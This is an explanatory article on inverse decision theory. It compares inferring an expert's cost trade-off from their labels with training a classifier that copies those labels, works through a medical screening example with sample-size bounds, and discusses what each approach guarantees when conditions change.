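# Inferring an Expert's Costs or Copying Their Labels When Conditions Change

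## What an expert's labels reveal, and two ways to learn from them

Inverse decision theory is a way of inferring what a decision-maker cares about from their decisions. It applies when someone sorts cases into two classes without knowing for certain where each belongs, such as when a doctor chooses whom to treat, a court whom to convict, or a bank whom to refuse a loan. The decision-maker can err by acting unnecessarily or by failing to act when needed, and their labels reflect how they trade one error against the other. An analyst with a record of the labels can try to infer that trade-off and apply it to new cases, or can train a classifier to reproduce the labels directly. While conditions stay the same, a competent expert's trade-off and a good copy of their labels lead to nearly the same decisions. In the medical example, those decisions can diverge when the disease becomes rarer, the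 mix of patients changes, or the clinic adds or drops a test.

### A doctor, a score and a cutoff

In a hypothetical clinic, one patient in five has a certain disease. A test gives every patient a score. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for healthy patients and mean 2 for diseased ones. The two distributions overlap, so no score shows for certain whether a patient has the disease. The doctor sees only the score. She considers missing a diseased patient nine times as bad as treating a healthy one.

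The case, x, is everything she observes about a patient. The true class, Y, is 1 if the patient is diseased and 0 if the patient is healthy. The label, Ŷ, is her decision, which equals 1 if she treats. The risk, q(x), is the probability that Y = 1 given x, which statisticians also call the posterior probability.

Bayes' rule supplies the risk. Before the test, the odds of disease are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1/4. A score of x multiplies those odds by the relative frequency of that score among diseased and healthy patients, which for these two normal curves is e^(2x − 2). After the test, then,

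odds of disease at score x = ¼ · e^(2x − 2).

If the doctor treats, she makes a false alarm with probability 1 − q(x). If she does not, then with probability q(x) she makes an error nine times as costly. Treating has the lower expected cost when 9q(x) exceeds 1 − q(x), that is, when the odds q(x)/(1 − q(x)) exceed 1/9. Setting the odds, ¼ · e^(2x − 2), equal to 1/9 gives x = 1 + ½ ln(4/9) = 0.59. This is her cutoff, the score at which her label switches.

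Odds of 1/9 correspond to a risk of 0.1, so her rule can be described as treating patients who score 0.59 or more, or as treating patients whose risk is 0.1 or more. At this clinic, both descriptions cover the same patients. But the risk threshold depends only on how she weighs the two errors against each other, while the score threshold also depends on how common the disease is and how sick and healthy patients score on the test.

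Of every 1,000 patients, she treats 184 of the 200 who are diseased and misses 16. She also treats 221 of the 800 who are healthy. More than half of the people she treats are healthy, and given her costs she is right to treat them. A doctor who thought the two errors equally bad would treat only patients who score at least 1.69, the score at which disease is as likely as health.

### Four costs, one number

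The "nine times as bad" hides some bookkeeping, because correct decisions have costs too. Write C₁₀ for the cost of treating a healthy patient, C₀₁ for missing a diseased one, C₀₀ for rightly leaving a healthy patient alone and C₁₁ for rightly treating a diseased one, with the label as the first index and the true class as the second. These four numbers make up the cost matrix. Treating a case with risk q costs C₁₀(1 − q) + C₁₁q on average, and leaving it costs C₀₀(1 − q) + C₀₁q. Treating is at least as good when

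q ≥ c, where c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ − C₀₀ + C₀₁ − C₁₁).

The four costs therefore affect the decision only through c. Elkan (2001) derived this formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that a two-by-two cost matrix has only one degree of freedom for decisions. The argument requires Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions: in each class, a wrong label must cost more than a right one. If both conditions hold, c lies strictly between 0 and 1. If only one holds, the best policy is to give every case the same label.

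Suppose the doctor assigns a harm of 10, in some unit, to leaving a healthy patient untreated (the visit itself is a nuisance), 40 to treating a healthy patient, 130 to treating a diseased patient and 400 to leaving a diseased patient untreated. The avoidable harm is 30 for a false alarm and 270 for a miss, so c = 30/(30 + 270) = 0.1. Very different matrices would give the same c, and no one could distinguish them using any record of her labels.

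Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a stronger version. They scale the costs so that a false positive costs c, a false negative costs 1 − c and correct labels cost nothing. For every possible rule, the expected cost under the full matrix equals a constant a times the expected cost under the scaled one, plus a constant b. In the example, a is 300 and b is 34, the average harm that would remain if the doctor never made a mistake. Because b is the same for every rule, it doesn't affect which rule is best. But b depends on how many patients have the disease, so it matters when comparing total costs between two populations.

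Elkan's example of an incoherent matrix illustrates the difference. A German credit dataset came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. He compares a bank that has one customer in each of the matrix's four cells with a bank that has four customers who all repay their loans. Their assets should differ by 8, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. If the matrix is corrected to 0 for any refusal, a cost of 5 for a bad loan and a gain of 1 for a good one, c stays at 1/6. The faulty matrix therefore still gives the right decision on each applicant, even though it gets the difference between the two banks wrong.

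With the scaled costs, treating a case costs c(1 − q) and leaving it untreated costs (1 − c)q. The cq terms cancel when we subtract, so treating costs c − q more than not treating. At the clinic, where c = 0.1, this gives the following figures.

| Score x | Risk q(x) | Cost of treating | Cost of leaving | Difference, c − q | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.067 | 0 |
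| 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | switches to 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.180 | −0.100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.035 | 0.584 | −0.549 | 1 |

Labelling a case positive when its risk is at least c is the threshold rule. It minimises expected cost, and Laidlaw and Russell show that any other optimal rule can differ from it only on cases whose risk is exactly c, where the choice makes no difference. (In their paper "risk" means expected loss, not q(x).)

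The difference column also shows how much departing from the rule adds to the expected cost. Leaving a patient with a score of 2 untreated adds 0.549, and treating a patient with a score of 0.5 adds 0.016. A rule's excess cost is the average of these amounts over all patients, which equals the difference between its expected cost and that of the best rule for the same c under the same conditions. The doctor's own rule has an expected cost of 36.5 per 1,000 patients. Using her value of c, the rule with a cutoff of 1.69 has an expected cost of 71.9, an excess of 35.4.

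Medicine has used thresholds of this kind for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two for the common situation in which a doctor can also order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower probability of disease, treats at once above the higher one, and tests in between. With no test to order, there is a single threshold, which *How do physicians decide to treat* describes as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. This threshold varies with the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

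*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* provides a little evidence that real clinicians' treatment thresholds can stay steady when the risk changes. The threshold was a 62.8% probability of influenza before clinicians saw a home test result and 59.4% afterwards, with overlapping confidence intervals. The study used written vignettes and the clinicians' own probability estimates, so it provides little information about how a threshold might change over years or in a different hospital.

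### The data that each method needs

A clone is a classifier that an analyst trains on pairs of cases and labels, (x, Ŷ), to predict the expert's label from the case. With enough of the clinic's files, a clone would learn to output 1 for scores above 0.59 and 0 for scores below. Training does not use the true class, so nobody has to find out which patients turned out to be ill, which helps where follow-up is slow or expensive. For the same reason, the clone contains no estimate of the disease, and an analyst could train it without knowing what the doctor was screening for.

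To infer c, the analyst needs the same pairs and also the risk of each case. The analyst sorts the cases by risk and finds where the labels switch. Suppose the doctor left untreated a patient with a score of 0.5 and a risk of 0.084, and treated another with a score of 0.7 and a risk of 0.121. If she follows the threshold rule, c lies between those two risks, and more patients near the switch narrow the interval.

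In practice, estimating the risks requires knowing who had the disease among enough patients with various scores. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the decision-maker and the analyst know the full distribution of cases and true classes, though they concede that this rarely holds in practice. The analyst also needs risks to apply the inferred c. Even if c is known to be 0.1, it can't be used to make decisions at a new clinic until someone can estimate each patient's risk there.

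The outcomes can come from patients other than the expert's own. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) studied how glaucoma specialists treat raised eye pressure, which sometimes leads to glaucoma. They wrote 50 simulated cases modelled on patients in a large clinical trial and calculated each case's five-year risk with a published formula. Without seeing the risks, the specialists rated how likely they would be to recommend treatment in each case on a seven-point scale. Boland and Lehmann then fitted a regression of each specialist's recommendations on the risks and defined the specialist's threshold as the risk at which "yes" and "no" were equally likely.

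This design avoids asking doctors to state probabilities, which a lot of earlier research had found they do badly. Across the 56 specialists in the analysis, the average threshold was a 23% risk. The most common values fell between 10% and 20%, close to the 15% that expert opinion had suggested and the 10% from a formal decision analysis. The average deserves less weight than the most common values because three specialists never recommended treatment, and Boland and Lehmann set each of these specialists' thresholds halfway between the highest risk in the cases and 100%, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Any error in the risk formula also affects the thresholds, since the specialists' own estimates of some patients' risk may have differed from the calculated ones.

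### Origins in cervical screening

The name and the general method come from work on cervical cancer. Decision theory can identify the best screening strategy only after someone has put numbers on the harm of an unnecessary treatment or a missed lesion. Those numbers are hard to agree on, especially when they must cover both patients' health and money. A group of statisticians and physicians in Houston therefore started with the strategy doctors already followed and looked for the losses that would justify it.

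In an early version, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, modelled the standard sequence of tests. A woman with a positive Pap smear has a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix. If that is positive she has a biopsy, and if the biopsy is positive she is treated. The group took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and a sample of 624 women, assumed that the sequence was optimal, and derived linear bounds on the costs. Treating straight after a positive colposcopy would be better than the standard sequence if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy, so anyone who defends the biopsy must think the loss is at least that large. The bounds also put the ratio of cost to benefit at 0.0862 or more. If that ratio is read as the harm of a false alarm over the harm of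 a miss, it corresponds to a c of at least about 0.08.

Kalatu Davies, a member of the group, wrote a doctoral thesis on the method at Rice University in 2005. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) set out the method in full in a statistics journal, in *Inverse decision theory*. They defined the task as finding the region in the space of losses where an accepted procedure is optimal, and they reported evidence in favour of the standard of care. Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007) applied the same approach to the same disease in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, but concluded that the standard was "probably not optimal". They found that a rule requiring a confirmatory biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear did better.

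The reversal makes sense because the method supports two kinds of argument. An analyst who trusts the rule can learn about the losses from it, while one who already has a view of which losses are reasonable can use the region to judge the rule. An analyst cannot use the same labels for both purposes at once, and any inferred cost depends on the prior belief that the expert was deciding well.

Laidlaw and Russell applied the method to the record of an individual's decisions instead of accepted strategies, and estimated c to a stated precision instead of finding a region of losses. Their running example is an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. They give several reasons to estimate c rather than just learn to predict the doctor's labels. One can compare the estimate with guidelines on how to weigh the errors, and use it to find better decisions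 than those of a doctor who falls short of her own aims. They write that it also allows better prediction of human behaviour "across distribution shift or in unseen environments".

Later work has repeated that last claim without testing it on people. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) let the learning program choose which cases the expert labels next. They cite Laidlaw and Russell for the view that scoring the estimate of the threshold directly is more robust to distribution shift, but their experiments used simulated experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) returns to sets of costs. It derives them from the choices of an agent that faces different misclassification costs in several environments and incurs a cost for each further observation before it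 decides.

### What can change between source and target

The source is the set of conditions under which the expert gave the labels, and the target is the set under which someone will use what the analyst learned. "Distribution shift" means any difference between the two in how cases and true classes occur. For a rule based on risk, it matters most which conditions stay the same.

In a base-rate change, which statisticians call label shift, the share of positives changes, but positives and negatives each look the same as before. At a second clinic, diseased patients' scores would still centre on 2 and healthy patients' on 0, but the diseased would no longer make up 20% of patients. The risk at any given score would change because the odds of disease before the test had changed. Elkan assumes that each class stays the same in this way to derive how probabilities should change with the base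 rate.

In a case-mix change, or covariate shift, the frequency of different cases changes while the risk of any given case stays the same. A clinic might begin to see more patients with high scores, while a patient with a score of 1 still has a risk of 0.2. The overall share of diseased patients would usually rise too, so a new base rate is not enough to show which change occurred. Telling them apart requires checking whether the distribution of scores within each class or the risk at each score has stayed the same.

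When the available information changes, so does what x contains. For example, the clinic might buy a second test or lose access to patients' histories. Even if the patients and their diseases stay the same, q(x) is now a probability conditional on different evidence, and two patients who used to look identical may have different values of q(x). The clone may also lack an input it needs or be unable to use a new one.

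### Predicting the expert and serving the expert's values

An analyst who transfers a rule from source to target may want to predict the labels the expert would give there, or to make the decisions that best serve what the expert values. People often treat these aims as the same because, in the source, achieving one also achieves the other when the expert decides well.

Suppose the doctor moves to a town where the disease is rarer. If she keeps her cutoff of 0.59 out of habit, the clone still predicts her labels perfectly, although the cutoff no longer fits her own costs. The threshold rule, with c = 0.1 and the new town's risks, would serve her values better but predict her labels less well. If she instead adjusts her cutoff to the new risks, the threshold rule predicts her labels and serves her values, while the clone fails at both. Whether real doctors adjust is an empirical question that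 can't be answered from the mathematics of c. Laidlaw and Russell hope to predict behaviour in unseen environments, which depends on an expert who adjusts. Their other aim, to improve on a suboptimal doctor, concerns her values and doesn't depend on whether she adjusts.

The aims also call for different measurements. Agreement with the expert's labels measures how well a rule predicts them, and it counts every disagreement equally. Excess cost measures how well the rule serves the expert's values, and it weights each disagreement by the gap between q and c. A rule could differ from the doctor's on many patients with risks near 0.1 and add almost no excess cost, while another could differ on only a few patients with scores around 2 and do serious harm.

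An inferred c can misrepresent the expert's values, because it comes from labels that may be mistaken. If the doctor with c = 0.1 had mistakenly used a cutoff of 1.69 at the first clinic, the risk at that cutoff would have been 0.5. An analyst who assumed she made good decisions would then have concluded that she thought a missed case no worse than a false alarm.

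## Recovering the expert's costs from the labels

An analyst who assumes that the doctor follows the threshold rule can recover c from her labels. The analyst estimates each patient's risk, sorts the patients by risk, finds where the labels switch from 0 to 1, and reports every value of c that fits.

### Ten patients

First, the analyst fits a model that predicts Y from x, using past patients whose disease status eventually became known. At this clinic a logistic regression would be enough, because the log odds of disease are linear in the score (2x − 3.39). The fitted model then gives the risk at any score, including for patients whom nobody followed up.

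The table shows ten patients from the doctor's files, sorted by risk. The last column gives the values of c consistent with each label under the threshold rule.

| Order of visit | Score x | Risk q(x) | Label | Values of c that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | −1.1 | 0.004 | 0 | above 0.004 |
| 9th | −0.4 | 0.015 | 0 | above 0.015 |
| 1st | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0 | above 0.040 |
| 7th | 0.3 | 0.058 | 0 | above 0.058 |
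| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.084 | 0 | above 0.084 |
| 10th | 0.7 | 0.121 | 1 | 0.121 or less |
| 6th | 0.9 | 0.170 | 1 | 0.170 or less |
| 2nd | 1.4 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.357 or less |
| 8th | 2.0 | 0.649 | 1 | 0.649 or less |
| 5th | 2.6 | 0.860 | 1 | 0.860 or less |

Only values above 0.084 and no greater than 0.121 fit all ten labels, which means the doctor considers a miss between 7.3 and 10.9 times as bad as a false alarm. The two patients on either side of the switch fix this interval, and the other eight labels do not narrow it further. Every value in the interval fits equally well, so reporting the midpoint, 0.102, is a convention.

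The interval accounts for the small number of labels but not for errors in the estimated risks. If the analyst's model doubled the odds of disease at every score, the same ten labels would give an interval from 0.155 to 0.215. More labels would narrow the interval around 0.18 instead of 0.1, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the labels.

Some intervals stay wide however many labels the analyst collects. Suppose the clinic's test reported only whether the score was above or below 1. A positive result would mean a risk of 0.570 and a negative one 0.045. If the doctor treated everyone with a positive result and nobody else, c could lie anywhere between those two figures, and data from more patients would not narrow the range. Swartz and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for cervical screening, which also relies on a few yes-or-no tests.

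Estimating the risks is harder when the analyst sees outcomes for only one of the two decisions. A court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have. A judge may also learn something at the hearing that the file leaves out, so two defendants who look identical to the analyst may receive different labels. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) handles both problems by comparing averages. If a judge releases only people whose risk, given everything she knows, is below c, then any group of people she releases has an average risk below c. So c is at least as high as the highest rate of missed court dates in any group of released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. By the same reasoning, c cannot exceed the lowest upper bound that the analyst can put on that rate for any group of detained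 defendants.

At the clinic, 16 of the 595 untreated patients (2.7%) and 184 of the 405 treated patients (45.4%) had the disease. From these totals alone, an analyst without scores can infer that c lies between 0.027 and 0.454. Scores narrow the range because they let the analyst compare treated and untreated patients whose risks were nearly the same.

Finding the upper limit requires knowing something about the people whose outcomes are missing. Rambachan shows that if the failure-to-appear rate among detained defendants could take any value, the judge's choices would always fit, since she might have had perfect private knowledge of who would fail to appear. In New York City, judges are assigned to defendants almost at random, which makes it possible to bound that rate.

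### How many decisions are enough

Laidlaw and Russell give a number of decisions that brings the estimate within ε of the true c with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

The formula uses the natural logarithm and assumes independent cases with known risks. The quantity p_c measures how common cases are near the threshold c. At least a share p_c ε of all cases must have a risk within ε above c, and at least the same share must have a risk within ε below it. Because p_c acts as a probability density, it can be greater than 1.

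The proof follows the table. The estimate is within ε of c once the record contains a case from each band. The case above c has label 1, so the estimate is at most c + ε, and the case below c has label 0, so the estimate is above c − ε. The chance that all m cases miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is at most e^(−m p_c ε). When m satisfies the formula, that chance is at most δ/2 for each band, so the record contains a case from both with probability at least 1 − δ.

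With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and p_c = 0.5, one case in a hundred falls in each band, and the formula gives 369 as the number of decisions needed. If p_c is 0.05 instead, only one case in a thousand falls in each band, and the number needed rises to 3,689. Cases near the threshold are fairly common at the doctor's clinic, where about 3.0% of patients have a risk between 0.10 and 0.12 and about 3.7% between 0.08 and 0.10. There p_c is 1.49, so 124 decisions are enough.

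An error of 0.02 matters when c is 0.1, because a value of 0.08 means the doctor considers a miss 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, while 0.12 means 7.3 times as bad. When the expert's threshold is low, estimating this ratio to within a few per cent requires a much smaller ε and proportionally more decisions.

The density condition is there because the aim is to estimate c, which is harder than predicting the labels. Standard learning theory guarantees that a threshold fitted to enough labels will predict most new labels from the same source, however the cases' risks are distributed. But when few cases lie near c, the fitted threshold can be far from c and still give nearly all the same labels. The error would also add little to the expected cost at the source. Using 0.12 instead of 0.1 at the clinic would add about 0.3 per 1,000 patients, compared with an expected cost of 36.5 for the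 doctor's own rule. The same error could add more in a target where many patients have risks between 0.10 and 0.12.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any way of estimating c, there is a decision problem on which fewer than log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions leave an error of at least ε with probability greater than δ. With the same δ and ε, this is about 29 decisions when p_c is 0.5 and 288 when it is 0.05. The two formulas differ by a factor of about 13 but depend on p_c and ε in the same way.

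The proof compares two experts, whose thresholds are ½ − ε and ½ + ε. Most of the cases they see have a risk of exactly 0 or 1, and a few have risks close to ½. Until one of those few turns up, the two experts give identical labels, so any estimate of the threshold is the same for both. It must be off by at least ε for one of them, because their thresholds are 2ε apart. The result applies to the hardest problems with a given p_c, so a particular clinic may need fewer decisions.

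### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing about c

A patient who scores 4 at the clinic has a 99% risk of disease. Doctors with c = 0.1, c = 0.5 and c = 0.9 would all treat that patient. The label shows only that c is no higher than 0.99, which almost everyone would have assumed already.

If every risk is exactly 0 or 1, the costs are impossible to recover, because every c strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same labels. Laidlaw and Russell show that for any ε below ¼ and any method, there is some c for which the method's estimate will be wrong by at least ε at least half the time, no matter how many decisions it uses. They give the example of a traveller who may be carrying a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine the traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who care more about freedom of movement will decide differently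 from people who care more about public health, so we can infer their priorities from their decisions.

Better information can therefore make an expert's costs harder to infer. Suppose a second clinic has the same disease rate and the same doctor but a more accurate test, on which diseased patients average 4 instead of 2. The doctor makes fewer mistakes there, but fewer of her patients have risks near 0.1, so the number of decisions that guarantees an error of at most 0.02 rises from 124 to about 1,060. An analyst who can choose where to observe an expert should prefer a setting with many doubtful cases, provided that the estimated risks there are reliable.

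### Choosing the next case

Eight of the labels in the ten files were of no use. An analyst who can ask the doctor about particular cases can avoid most of that waste. Robertson and colleagues describe a method called probabilistic bisection, in which a program keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of c and asks the expert to label a case whose risk equals the distribution's median. The answer shows on which side of the median c lies. The program then updates the distribution and asks about a case at the new median.

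If the expert never errs and the program starts by assuming that all values of c between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each answer halves the remaining range. At the clinic, the first five questions would concern patients with risks of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.094. The doctor would treat the first three but not the last two, which puts c between 0.094 and 0.125. Five answers are always enough to bring the midpoint of the range within 0.02 of c, compared with the 124 decisions given by the formula when the analyst must take patients as they come.

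The error shrinks so much faster because each question falls inside the interval known to contain c. When patients arrive at random, the chance that one falls inside the interval drops as the interval narrows, so halving the guaranteed error takes about twice as many decisions. Bisection halves it with one more question. Robertson and colleagues also prove that no other choice of question does better when the expert is reliable. If a question splits the interval into shares t and 1 − t, the expected share left after the answer is t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest when t is ½.

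Experts sometimes give the wrong label, so the program should not permanently discard half the range. If each answer is right with a fixed probability α greater than ½, the program multiplies its distribution by 2α on the side that the answer favours and by 2(1 − α) on the other. (The published pseudocode swaps these two factors, but the accompanying text makes the intended direction clear.) The error still falls geometrically, though more slowly as α approaches ½.

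A fixed α is optimistic, however, because a doctor is most likely to waver over patients whose risk is close to her threshold, and those are the patients the program asks about. Robertson and colleagues allow for this by having the program show the expert several cases of similar risk until a statistical test determines which label is more common. Each step then takes more labels as the program gets closer to c, and the guaranteed rate of improvement becomes slower than one over the square root of the number of labels.

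They tested the method on the Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset, which has 569 cases with 30 features each. The experts were simulated, and each used a random subset of the features. The table gives the error in the estimated threshold, averaged over 30 runs. "Passive" means the labels came from a fixed set of cases, and "active" means the program chose the cases.

| Method and number of labels | Expert used 15 features | Expert used 25 features | Expert used all 30 features |
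|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, 15 labels | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Passive, 30 labels | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
| Active, 15 labels | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Active, 30 labels | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.047 |

Active querying cut the error by roughly two thirds or more. But going from 15 labels to 30 made little difference to either method in most of these comparisons, contrary to what the theory would suggest. One possible reason is that a dataset this small contains few tumours with risks near the threshold, so the program soon runs out of useful cases to ask about. The reference value is also imperfect, because Robertson and colleagues measured each error against the threshold that passive estimation gives from the whole training set. The test therefore measures how quickly each method approaches that threshold more than how close it comes to the simulated expert's costs. For a doctor with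 c = 0.1, even an error of 0.05 would leave a wide range of ratios, from about 6 to 19.

Active querying also needs an expert who has time to answer. Laidlaw and Russell consider active querying infeasible in many settings and worry that people describe their preferences differently from how they act on them. Asking for labels on realistic files reduces the second problem because labeling them is close to the doctor's ordinary work, although she still knows that no patient's treatment depends on her answer.

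### A loss that only restates the labels

So far the loss has depended only on the label and the true class. If the analyst lets it depend on the case in any way, the doctor's labels can be explained perfectly by a loss of 1 for every decision that differs from hers and 0 for every decision that agrees. A loss built this way can explain any labels, even those of a doctor who treated patients according to the first letter of their surname. Minimising it at a new clinic means giving each patient the label that the doctor would have given at the old clinic. A clone does the same, so the analyst has learned nothing that the clone lacks.

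Empty fits of this kind are common in inference about goals. *Inverse linear optimization* infers the linear objective someone was maximising from the options they chose. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) points out that an all-zero objective always scores perfectly on one standard measure of fit, because it makes every option equally good and so no choice counts as a mistake. Scaling the two error costs to sum to 1 rules out the all-zero solution here, but not a loss that varies freely with x.

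Assuming that only false alarms and misses have costs is also not enough if c can differ from case to case. Rambachan proves this for a broad class of decisions. If every recorded characteristic can affect the costs, any pattern of choices fits some set of costs, as long as the assumptions about missing outcomes allow the people the judge detained to be at least as risky as similar people she released.

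Requiring all ten patients to share one c rules out most patterns of labels. Ten labels can form 1,024 patterns, all of which fit if each patient may have a separate c. With one shared c, only 11 fit, one for each place where the switch can fall. These include the patterns in which the doctor treats everyone or nobody.

A shared c also lets the analyst use one patient's label to decide about another. Suppose that a patient in the target scores 0.9 but has a risk of only 0.05. In the source, that score meant a risk of 0.170, and the doctor treated. If a score of 0.9 had its own c, her label would show only that this c was at most 0.170, so she might or might not treat at a risk of 0.05. But if c is the same for everyone, the patient who scored 0.5 is also evidence. The doctor left that patient untreated at a risk of 0.084, so she should leave this one untreated too. A clone would treat, because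 it has learned that the doctor treats people who score 0.9.

The advantage over copying therefore comes from assuming that the loss depends only on the decision and the true class. Under this assumption, a case's features can affect the label only through the risk, so the label can change when the risk does. The labels from the source clinic cannot confirm the assumption. A higher score always means a higher risk at this clinic, so a doctor who applied a fixed cutoff to the score would also produce one of the same 11 patterns. The analyst has to justify the assumption on other grounds, and the advantage over copying depends on it being true.

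### Costs that really do vary

For many decisions, c varies from case to case. Missing a disease may do more harm to a patient of 30 than to one of 90, and a treatment may be more dangerous for a pregnant woman. If the analyst ignores these differences, the estimated threshold won't fit any particular kind of patient, but allowing for every possible difference would again produce a loss that can fit any labels. The analyst therefore has to specify in advance how the costs may vary to learn something that still applies when conditions change.

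One option is to let c differ between a few groups. Laidlaw and Russell propose this as a test of fairness, splitting the record by an attribute such as whether a patient has insurance and estimating a separate c for each group. If a doctor treats insured patients when their risk reaches 0.1 but uninsured patients only when it reaches 0.3, she is weighing the same two errors differently, unless she misjudges the risks in one of the groups. Each group needs enough decisions of its own, so with p_c = 0.5 in every group, estimating ten thresholds to the precision above would take 3,690 decisions instead of 369. With only one patient per group, some value of c again fits whatever the doctor did.

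Another option is to assume a cost formula with one unknown. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) describes earlier work on fraud detection that set the cost of missing a fraudulent transaction equal to its amount, A, and the cost of a false alarm equal to a fixed investigation fee, F. Work of this kind takes the costs as given and trains a classifier to suit them, but an analyst can also use the formula to infer F from a bank's decisions. If q is the probability of fraud, a bank that minimises expected cost investigates when F(1 − q) is no more than Aq, which means F is at most Aq/(1 − q). The analyst can therefore sort transactions by Aq/(1 − q) instead of by q and find the value at which the bank starts to investigate. If the bank investigated a payment of 200 with a 5% risk of fraud, F is at most about 10.5. If it let through a payment of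 60 with a 10% risk, F is more than about 6.7. The risk threshold varies with the amount, but all the labels help to estimate the same F, which also applies to amounts the bank has never seen.

When the cost of an error isn't recorded, Kang and Mussmann suggest deriving it for each case from how strongly people agree about that case. If ten annotators vote 10 to 0 that a comment is toxic, the opposite label is clearly wrong, but if they vote 6 to 4, either label is defensible. Their formula makes an error in the first case about seven times as costly as one in the second. They also derive costs from confidence ratings, or from the distance between a measurement and an official cutoff, such as a blood pressure of 130. On one dataset of online comments, a classifier got 5.3% of labels wrong but incurred only 1.8% of the maximum possible cost, because most of its errors were on comments the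 annotators disagreed about.

Setting costs from experts' votes or from distance to an official cutoff is a sensible way to grade a classifier, but it doesn't recover anyone's trade-off between false alarms and misses. Costs from votes refine the loss that penalizes disagreement with the expert by making the penalty larger where the experts were surer. If the base rate changed, the old votes would contain no information about how the decisions should change. Costs based on distance from an official cutoff assume the threshold that inverse decision theory is meant to infer.

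A third approach divides the features into those that may affect the costs and those that may affect only the risk. Rambachan calls this an exclusion restriction. For example, an analyst might allow a judge to weigh errors differently for defendants of different races, but assume that a record of missed court dates matters only because it helps to predict whether the defendant will appear. Data could contradict this assumption. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, the judge releases some groups and detains others with different records. If the released groups miss court more often than the detained groups possibly could have if released, no costs of the permitted kind explain her choices.

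Rambachan suggests three ways to choose the division. The analyst can follow the assumptions of earlier research on the same kind of decision, rely on legal and social norms about what ought to count, or repeat the analysis under several divisions and report how the conclusions change. The third is the most informative when nobody is sure what the expert cares about, because it shows how much the costs must vary to explain the labels.

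Choosing the wrong characteristics for the model can give the inferred costs the wrong meaning. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) estimates what policymakers value from the order in which a programme ranks the people it might help. Suppose a policymaker favours one racial group, and the analyst's model includes income but leaves out race. If income and race are correlated, the analyst may conclude that the policymaker favours people with a certain income. The paper therefore recommends including characteristics that raise concerns about bias as well as those policymakers say they want to prioritise. The mistaken model might reproduce the ranking fairly well in the source population. In a population where race and income are less closely related, it would favour different people from those the policymaker would choose.

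## Copying the labels: what the clone learns and what each method guarantees elsewhere

Training a clone takes only the clinic's files and the doctor's labels. The clone usually gives each patient a score, which is easy to mistake for a risk.

### What the clone's score means

Most classifiers compute a score s(x) between 0 and 1 and output the label 1 when the score is at least 0.5. A common way to fit the score is to minimise the log loss, which is −ln s(x) for each patient the doctor treated and −ln(1 − s(x)) for each patient she didn't treat. Suppose she treats a share r of the patients with a given x. The average loss on those patients is −r ln s − (1 − r) ln(1 − s), which is smallest when s = r. With enough files and a flexible enough model, s(x) therefore approaches the probability that the doctor treats a patient with that x.

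Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, call a loss "proper" when predicting the true probability minimises it. This is the probability of whichever class the training data record, so the same program would estimate the risk q(x) if trained on Y, but estimates how likely the doctor is to say yes if trained on Ŷ.

These two probabilities can be far apart. The doctor treats everyone who scores 0.59 or more, so the clone gives a patient who scores 0.7 a score near 1, although the patient's risk of disease is 0.121. A nurse who read the clone's score as the probability of disease would overestimate that risk about eightfold.

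If the doctor's cutoff varies from day to day, the clone's score takes intermediate values, but these values still describe her behaviour. Suppose her cutoff varies around 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The clone's score is then 0.5 for a patient at 0.59, because she treats such patients half the time. An analyst who knew that c = 0.1 and used it as the threshold for the clone's score would treat every patient whom the doctor would treat at least a tenth of the time. That would lower the cutoff to 0.34, where the risk is 0.062, as if a miss were 15 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than nine times. The doctor's labels already reflect her costs, so the analyst would be counting them twice.

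### Why a new threshold does not change the trade-off

Suppose a second doctor at the same clinic considers the two errors equally bad. His c is 0.5 and his best cutoff is 1.69. With a risk model, the analyst would only have to change c from 0.1 to 0.5. But the clone of the first doctor scores every patient either 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 produces the first doctor's labels.

The score of a clone fitted to a limited number of files would rise steeply instead of jumping, so a very high threshold would move the clone's cutoff somewhat. But the steepness depends on the number of files and the program's settings, and the labels don't show which threshold would correspond to c = 0.5.

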